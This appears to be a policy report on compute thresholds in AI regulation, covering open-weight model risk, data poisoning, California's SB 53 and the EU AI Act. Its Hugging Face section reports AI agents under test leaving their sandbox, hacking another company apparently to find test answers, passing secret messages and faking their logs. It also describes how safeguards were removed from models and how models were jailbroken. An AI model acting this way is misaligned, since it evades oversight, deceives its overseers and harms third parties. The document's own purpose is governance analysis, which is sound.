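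Size was a much poorer guide to danger across the two families. Without safeguards, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a higher danger score than the 405-billion-parameter Llama. The Qwen model scored lower on biology, with 75% of its answers correct, but it answered 98% of the dangerous requests, compared with 80% for the Llama. A danger score that treats willingness and knowledge as interchangeable may rank these two models wrongly, since an attacker could keep working on the Llama until it refused less. Even so, a rule based on parameter count would treat the two models very differently, though their biological knowledge differed by only ten percentage points.

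Within each family, the researchers used the same data to remove the safeguards from models of every size, so the comparison is nearly matched. The models' original training varied more, since the five Llamas came from three successive releases. Models may also be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones about the same subject, in which case all the scores are too high.

### Larger models learn bad behaviour faster

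A model can also pick up harmful behaviour from bad examples in its training data. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on data that contained a small share of harmful examples. Larger models learned the harmful behaviour from less exposure than smaller ones.

The study covered three ways this could happen. Someone might fine-tune a model to do harm, a company might fail to notice bad examples in its own data, or an outsider might plant them there. Unnoticed bad examples are a particular concern with open weights, because thousands of companies can adapt the same model with data that its developer never sees. Bowen and colleagues also found that closed GPT models remained vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning data, despite moderation systems meant to catch it.

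This finding fits with the FAR.AI team's other work on adversarial training, in which larger classifiers needed fewer examples to become resistant to attack. Larger models seem to learn more from each example, whether good or bad, so anyone who retrains a published model gets the same benefit from its size as its developer.

These two studies are the best evidence that a model's size affects its worst-case capability and how easily its good behaviour can be undone. They contradict the idea that targeted training makes size irrelevant, at least for open-weight models, because the researchers removed the training that had kept the large Llama's danger score at 0.03. But neither study covers a wide range of model generations, and newer models can be more capable at the same size.

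### How quickly open models catch up

Since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on an index of general ability, according to Epoch AI. The lag depends partly on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

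Open models' lag behind the frontier has shortened in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. By mid-2026, the lag was four to seven months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model four months older on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

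GLM-5.3 can also do some real hacking. Epoch AI reports that it turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

Most of the leading open models are large. The investor Tunguz's list of those released or previewed in July 2026 includes one with 975 billion parameters and another with 2.4 trillion. Smaller models take longer to catch up with the best models. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run a model as good as the best models from six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models for particular tests.

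If that estimate still holds, keeping open models small delays the spread of a dangerous ability by about a year, perhaps only a few months longer than if developers released large ones. A fixed limit on size would also protect less each year. Wallace and colleagues expect even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

### Releases and government positions in 2026

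OpenAI hoped that other developers would use its worst-case tests as a guide, but at least one leading developer, Z.ai, has been far less open about safety. It published no framework for managing severe risks for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (August 2026). Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

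Outside groups have tested GLM-5.2 instead. The nonprofit SaferAI found that it refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. This comparison measures default behaviour, not worst-case capability. AISI also reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

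Closed models also have weak safeguards. FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on a wide range of requests, though the models' developers can still fix these weaknesses.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees large benefits in open weights. Hospitals or companies can run open models without sending their data to anyone, and safety researchers can study them from the inside. But AISI also sees a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" when a model has dangerous abilities. It therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, by using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. It recommends combining several protections, including safer training and independent audits, and says that no current method guarantees safety.

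The American and Chinese governments had done less about this risk by August 2026. The White House had a voluntary scheme for reviewing some closed models for hacking ability, but it reportedly did not cover open ones. President Xi Jinping supported open weights while calling for human control of AI. Graham Webster of Stanford said China's rules were aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. The EU does regulate open-weight models but exempts some from part of its rules.

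## California's compute threshold and the Hugging Face incident

California was the first American state to regulate the developers of the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law uses training compute to decide which models it covers, and two events in its first year cast doubt on that choice. In July, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems, and state officials concluded that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the break-in. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below the law's compute threshold.

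### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. That many operations would take about 28 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s running at top speed, 13 times the chip-hours OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b. A dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would reach the threshold after training on about 41 trillion tokens.

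Any company that trains a frontier model, or starts to, has some basic transparency duties, such as publishing a report when it releases the model. The strictest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, according to LexBlog, are those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services regular assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

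Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that all frontier developers, large or not, must report "critical safety incidents" to the emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The public doesn't see these reports, because the Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the state trusts AI companies to design their own safety practices because they have much of the relevant expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. The compute threshold therefore determines which models the state learns about, and models below it aren't necessarily safe. In the law's findings, legislators wrote that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" might one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB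 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Newsom had made a stronger version of this point in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he warned that a law focused on "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped other parts of the bill, including annual outside audits and a required means of shutting models down.

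### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the act, unlike most such frameworks, has no whistleblower protections. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state has already opened registration for large developers. A register should help officials identify the companies the law covers, which has been hard to do in California.

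The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits could give the state information about how a company trains and tests its models, which a compute figure can't provide.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 could also cover models that use little compute themselves, because it applied to models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of compute. The state removed that clause in March 2026.

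Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then distils it into a small one with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The original act would have covered both models if the second cost enough to make. The amended act covers only the first, even if the small model has learned most of what makes the large one dangerous. The clause would have closed this gap only crudely, because some distilled models are much weaker than the models they learn from, and the cost of distillation doesn't measure how much they have learned.

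### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. For these tests, it had turned off safeguards that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

The models left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, reports that the models took about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

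OpenAI later allowed METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour as early as May. They also agreed not to judge how well the company's safeguards worked or how well it responded.

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed incidents of their own. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, said the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Someone had left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. Guru said one of the models was not a frontier model, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

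Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the same hearing that information about these incidents had come from voluntary disclosures and that no existing law had required the companies to report them.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

People have given different explanations for why SB 53 did not apply. A developer must report an event only if it involves a frontier model and counts as a critical safety incident. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

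- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
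- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to draw out such behaviour.

One explanation is that the harm was too small. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from the break-in, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the first three categories almost certainly don't apply, however much compute OpenAI used to train the models. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services seemed to favour this explanation, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

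The law's exclusion for safety evaluations appears only in the fourth category and covers evaluations designed to draw out deception. KQED also points to this exclusion, and Mission Local similarly describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, but OpenAI was evaluating hacking. Mission Local reports that the investigators found agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was deception outside an evaluation meant to produce it, but the category might still not apply, because the lawyer would also have to show that the deception revealed a greater catastrophic risk.

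Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has offered a third explanation, the law's reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold. He says California blamed the same thing in a review published in November. If the models were trained with less compute than the threshold, they were not frontier models under SB 53, and OpenAI would have had no duty to report the break-in even if it had injured someone. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how much compute OpenAI used to train each model.

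Snow's testimony doesn't settle the matter. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the office had received any reports through its new online portal, and Snow replied that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local took this to mean the threshold for reporting an incident. Bauer-Kahan listed several criteria in response, including compute, money and the amount of harm, and Snow did not say which one OpenAI had not met.

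It is unclear which companies had crossed the compute threshold when the law passed. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing it was no secret that none had met the law's thresholds. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, by outside analysts' estimates, a few models had exceeded 10²⁶ operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Bauer-Kahan may have been thinking of the harm tests as well. Seven months after the law took effect, the chair of the committee overseeing it could not tell whether any company was complying.

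Both explanations can be true, since an event can fail both the compute test and the incident test. Fixing the law may therefore require changing both tests. The table shows whether OpenAI would have had to report the break-in under different versions of SB 53, assuming that any lower threshold would have covered both models.

| Version of the law | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Models trained with less |
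|---|---|---|
| As it stands | Probably not | No |
| Lower compute threshold only | Probably not | Probably not |
| Broader definition of an incident only | Yes | No |
| Both changes | Yes | Yes |

Lowering the threshold would probably not have been enough, because the break-in would still have had to count as a critical safety incident. Broadening the definition of such an incident would have been enough only if at least one of the models involved was above the threshold.

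Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident because it had several ways to trigger reporting. That is doubtful if McCandlish is right about the compute, because SB 1047 used the same threshold. The bill's audits might still have revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's testing, but only if OpenAI had another model above the threshold.

### Proposals to change the law

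In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for signs that they might get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger security requirements throughout development.

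These changes would have addressed the harm and evaluation problems but not the compute problem, because OpenAI asked for earlier supervision of frontier models without asking California to change which models count as frontier.

The proposal might also help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors, according to an expert cited in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI says its new safeguards have been expensive and have delayed its research. Large companies may be able to handle such expenses and delays more easily than small ones, although SB 53's revenue test already exempts smaller companies from its strictest duties.

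At the August hearing, Guru suggested that legislators consider whether to lower the compute threshold, now that less capable models were also doing dangerous things. She also called for safety testing of sufficiently capable open-weight models before release. She said attackers were splitting their work into small steps, giving the simpler ones to less capable open models and returning to a frontier model to finish the attack. A rule that assesses each model separately could miss the danger from using them together.

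California's Government Operations Agency published its review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies how law can govern AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The main recommendations appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026):

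- The state, instead of the companies, would set baseline safety standards for "all AI companies". Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of safety incident and prepare verified plans for containing or shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help.

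These recommendations would do much more than change the compute threshold. Testing during training could have let the state learn about problems at OpenAI before the break-in, and wider incident reporting could have required the company to disclose the break-in. If the standards do apply to all AI companies, some duties would no longer depend on compute.

That raises the opposite problem of asking too much of a start-up with a small, harmless model. If every developer had to run the same demanding tests, they could cost such a company more than it spent on training, but tests that every developer could afford might miss the dangers of the strongest models. The state could set basic standards for everyone and require more testing where a model's abilities or uses justify it. Officials could still use compute to help decide which models to examine first.

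Newsom has signed two bills that provide some of the legal basis for independent testing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The broader recommendations would need new legislation.

The state can also act without SB 53. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in in November, alleging that it resulted from a lack of safeguards. A lawsuit may establish who should pay for past harm, but incident reporting is meant to warn officials early enough to prevent the next incident. Snow said OpenAI had detected similar behaviour from its agents in the weeks before the attack.

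### Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, meaning they were more capable than any earlier model in at least some ways. He did not give figures for individual models.

This is strong evidence that low compute no longer implies low capability. A model below California's threshold uses at most 2.6 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Yet by 2026, Anthropic's models could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system. McCandlish did not say which of these models were below the threshold, so this ability can't be tied to a particular amount of compute. But if even some of the leading models were below it, the law's definition of "frontier" no longer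 matches the ordinary meaning.

In October 2025, Carnegie predicted that other major laboratories would soon cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it also warned that better training methods could produce more capable and riskier models below it. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases fit the warning better than the prediction.

Advances such as better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs can reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If they halved it each year, a model as capable as one that needs 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP this year would need only 8 × 10²⁵ next year and would fall below the threshold. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes the same objection and adds that a fixed threshold would still cover older, less efficient models that had become comparatively weak.

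The legislature anticipated this problem and required the California Department of Technology to report each year, starting in 2027, on whether the law's definitions need updating. But the department can only recommend changes, which legislators would then have to pass. Because capabilities advance within months, a new threshold could be out of date soon after it took effect. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, as one federal proposal would, might cover many of the Claude models that California's law now misses, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how many without each model's compute figure.

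The lack of figures also limits what the disclosure shows about compute as a measure of capability. Most of the models may have used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in which case the threshold was only slightly too high and the strongest models might still be the ones that used the most compute. But the disclosure is also consistent with some of the leading models having used 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make compute a much poorer guide to capability.

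The law may still partly cover a low-compute Claude model. The word "most" suggests that Anthropic trained at least one model above the threshold, which is enough to make a company with its revenue a large frontier developer. Anthropic would then still need a published safety framework. But SB 53 would not require it to publish a report when it released a model below the threshold, or to tell the state about a serious incident involving one. Anthropic may do both voluntarily, as it did with the incidents Guru described, but the state would depend on that choice for information about some of the company's most capable models.

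None of this shows that models trained with less compute are safer. McCandlish's disclosure concerned compute and capability, but he did not compare the models' default behaviour, resistance to attack or worst-case capability. If a model trained with less compute is as capable as one trained with more, it could do as much harm without its safeguards.

There is some evidence that models below the threshold can be less safe. Carnegie reports that SB 53 would not have covered DeepSeek's latest models in 2025, although testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated they were far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the comparison wasn't matched, so low compute may not be the cause.

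Anthropic could provide better evidence, since it has models on both sides of the threshold or close to it. If it published these models' training compute alongside their audit scores and results from tests run without safeguards, outsiders could at least see whether risk changed at 10²⁶ operations.

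## The EU AI Act's thresholds and its treatment of small and open models

The European Union's AI Act has a lower compute threshold than California's law and applies it less rigidly. The European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on AI models through its AI Office, can exempt a model above the threshold, apply the strictest rules to one below it, or change the threshold. All three decisions depend mainly on how capable or widely used a model is, so safety training does little to change which rules apply.

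### The two thresholds

The Act's basic duties apply to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Commission chose this compute threshold because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. But one of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters and is above the threshold, while another has 3.8 billion and is below it.

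A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or transcribing speech, is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it. Evo 2 was trained with well over 10²³ FLOP but would probably fall outside the rules because it generates DNA sequences rather than language. President Biden's executive order set a lower compute threshold for biology models, but the EU's rules for general-purpose models do not.

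The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with these capabilities counts as having systemic risk, and its developer has heavier duties. According to Rijo, Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above this threshold by June 2025.

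The table shows the main duties for three kinds of general-purpose model.

| Duty | Open-source, no systemic risk | Other models, no systemic risk | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
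| Test the model and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model from cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times the lower threshold and a fourteenth of the upper one. Meta therefore has the basic duties for this model but not the heavier ones. It has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model before the rules took effect in August 2025.

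### Arguing that a large model is not a risk

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that its model will cross it, which may be before training starts. Under the Act's *Article 52*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must supply the evidence, and the heavier duties apply while the Commission decides.

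A developer can avoid the heavier duties by showing that its model has low capability. The European Commission will consider benchmark scores, forecasts of future scores, parameter count and details of the training data. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe, although safety training can help a developer meet the duties.

Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The first company's training goes badly, and its model performs far below the leaders and has no safety training. The second company produces a leading model that does very well in safety audits. Only the first company has a good case for an exemption.

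This makes sense if the aim is to limit worst-case capability. A regulator that exempted the largest Llama because it had a low danger score with safeguards would have missed the far higher score that Dombrowski and colleagues found when the safeguards were removed. The argument is weaker for closed models, since outsiders can't retrain them without the company's help, but attackers can still jailbreak them.

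Data filtering is a harder case because it reduces a capability instead of teaching the model to refuse, which is why the Commission asks developers about it. But a model counts as high-impact if it is among the most advanced overall, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did about as well on general tests as the unfiltered one. The developer of a leading model with no knowledge of virology would probably still have the heavier duties, and could present the filter as one way of meeting them.

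The standard also rises as models improve. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with almost four times the threshold amount of compute, but it could now argue that a 2024 model is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission would weigh that argument against how far the model exceeded the threshold.

### Designating a smaller model

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the Act's criteria for designation, begins with parameter count, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, and the types of input and output. The other criteria concern capability and reach. The Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions the number of business and individual users, the model's autonomy, and the tools it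 can use. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Act presumes that a model has high reach if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

A small model could therefore qualify because many companies use it as an agent. The criteria do not include how well a model refuses harmful requests or how it behaves in an audit, so the strength of its safeguards alone would neither qualify it nor exempt it. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but it would apply the same criteria.

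This power could help with the problem that Anthropic disclosed in California, where some of its most capable models fell below 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's rules would automatically cover any of those models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission could designate the rest, but it does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold by early December 2026.

### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold itself, unlike California's technology department. It does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Recital 111 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Those advances could justify a lower threshold, because developers need less compute to build a dangerous model. A higher threshold might make sense if many models above 10²⁵ FLOP were no longer close to the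 frontier.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the amendment. The amendment postponed duties for high-risk AI systems and simplified paperwork for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Some large open models may be very close to the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K3 would be just under it if Moonshot used as much training text as for K2. The Commission allows a 30% error in compute estimates, so a model reported at the threshold could have used as much as 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That error could determine whether the developer has to test for systemic risks.

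### The open-source exemption

The exemption in the table applies only if anyone can use, modify and share the model without paying, and the developer publishes its parameters, its architecture and instructions for use. A licence that bans commercial use doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires special permission above a certain number of users. A licence can restrict dangerous uses and still qualify if the restrictions are proportionate to the risk. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires special permission above 700 million monthly users, so the 8-billion-parameter version probably isn't exempt. Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba released under the standard Apache licence, is probably exempt.

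The Act justifies the exemption mainly on the grounds that open models help research and business, and that publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. Neither shows that a powerful model is harmless, so the exemption ends when a model is classified as posing a systemic risk. Open release can also make that risk harder to manage, because the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but the order would not delete copies already downloaded.

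Below 10²⁵ FLOP, the exemption frees developers of open models from producing technical documentation, which has to describe how they trained and tested the model and what the tests found. They need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The AI Office might therefore never learn whether a small open model had excellent safety training or none.

### Retraining someone else's model

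A company that modifies another developer's model can take on that developer's legal duties, but only for the modification. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified one does too.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a third of the original compute is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. Retraining it on 100 million tokens of harmful examples would take 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of that amount. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it must use a third of 10²³ FLOP as the threshold for a general-purpose model without systemic risk. The harmful retraining would still be below that threshold by a factor of about 7,000.

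The rule has the same weakness when an attacker restores knowledge that a developer filtered out. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, while the rule's threshold for a dense model is about 33%. Safety training that uses little compute would also fall below the threshold, so a company could make someone else's model safer without taking on new duties.

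The European Commission describes the one-third figure as indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that a company becomes responsible for a model when it publishes a version without safeguards, even if it used little compute. This argument would probably work best for a powerful model, because the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. It would not help against someone who retrains a model privately and never puts it on the market.

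For a systemic-risk model, the original developer still has to assess and reduce risks. The Commission set the one-third threshold partly because developers can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications, which implies that they should consider smaller ones. Removing safeguards takes little compute and is easy to foresee. But gpt-oss-120b was probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so this part of the Act would not have required OpenAI's worst-case tests. Retraining a small open model with little compute can leave both the original developer and the company that modified it without a duty to assess the danger.

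### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

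The AI Office began by requesting information from more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins because it considered the documents they had volunteered inadequate. It asked about security, outside testing and how the companies monitor use of their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the break-ins.

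### Why the next break-in might not be reportable

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, although California officials said state law did not require the company to report it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be.

Incidents qualify more easily under EU law. The Commission counts "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model", including cyberattacks, without requiring deaths or a billion dollars in damage. This wording seems to cover models that left a test environment and broke into another company, although it could be read more narrowly to cover only attacks on the model itself.

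The Act's definition of a general-purpose model creates a larger gap, which Huxiu describes as structural. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market. One of the models in OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. If the test had involved only the unreleased model, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report.

The Commission partly answers that argument in its guidelines. It treats a model's lifecycle as starting with pretraining, and developers must manage systemic risks throughout. It also counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service. The rules would be hardest to apply to an unreleased model used only in tests.

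These rules also leave a gap for smaller models, because only developers of systemic-risk models have to report serious incidents. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP broke into a company's systems, its developer would not have to report the incident unless the Commission had already designated the model as posing systemic risk. A later designation would not cover the incident, since the duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer.

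Even for large models, it is unclear how serious an incident must be to require a report. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI did not formally report another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report.

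GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident. The AI Office could therefore receive a report promptly and still depend on the company to say whether the cause was the model's training, a missing safeguard or a badly isolated test.

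## Proposals to replace or supplement compute thresholds

California and EU law both use training compute to identify the models that need the most attention, and both can miss a dangerous model. Critics have proposed lowering the thresholds, replacing them with another measure, or regulating companies instead of models. Few of these proposals would give a developer credit for good safety training, and there are sound reasons for that.

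### Why lawmakers chose compute

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues give the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They argue that more training compute generally produces a more capable model, and that no developer can train a model without compute. Compute is also a number, so officials and companies can agree on what it means. A developer can estimate it before training, and officials can check it afterwards. Large amounts cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities, individual researchers and small companies.

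The ability to estimate compute before training is the hardest of these advantages to replace. A developer that plans to train a dense model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens of text can calculate that training will take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold. So even before there is a model to test, a regulator can ask what precautions the company will take.

Pistillo and colleagues want a compute threshold that triggers closer scrutiny and that lawmakers can update, though they don't claim that compute measures risk precisely. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, describes how this could work in two stages. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and the government would restrict only the models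 that failed. If the next generation of models turned out to be harmless, the government could raise the threshold.

The article also concedes that compute is a poor guide to some harms, including racial bias and sexual images made without consent. Small models can cause both, and compute thresholds aren't designed to detect either.

### How the link to capability has weakened

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether a model's risks change at some particular amount of compute. A threshold makes sense only if the models above it are, on the whole, more dangerous than those below it, though the risk doesn't have to change suddenly at exactly 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

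That was a reasonable assumption when the EU drafted its AI Act. According to an article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind policy writers, pretraining then accounted for 90% to 99% of all training compute, and more pretraining reliably made models more capable. Developers have since found other ways to improve their models.

Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while o1-high, a reasoning model, scored 77%. On hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that the same amount of extra pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. These are estimates, since OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o. The reasoning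 model also does more computation for each answer, which accounts for some of the gain.

Compute thresholds treat pretraining and reasoning training alike. If a model was pretrained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reasoning training added a tenth, the total would be only 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is still far below California's threshold, even though the model might have become much better at planning a cyberattack.

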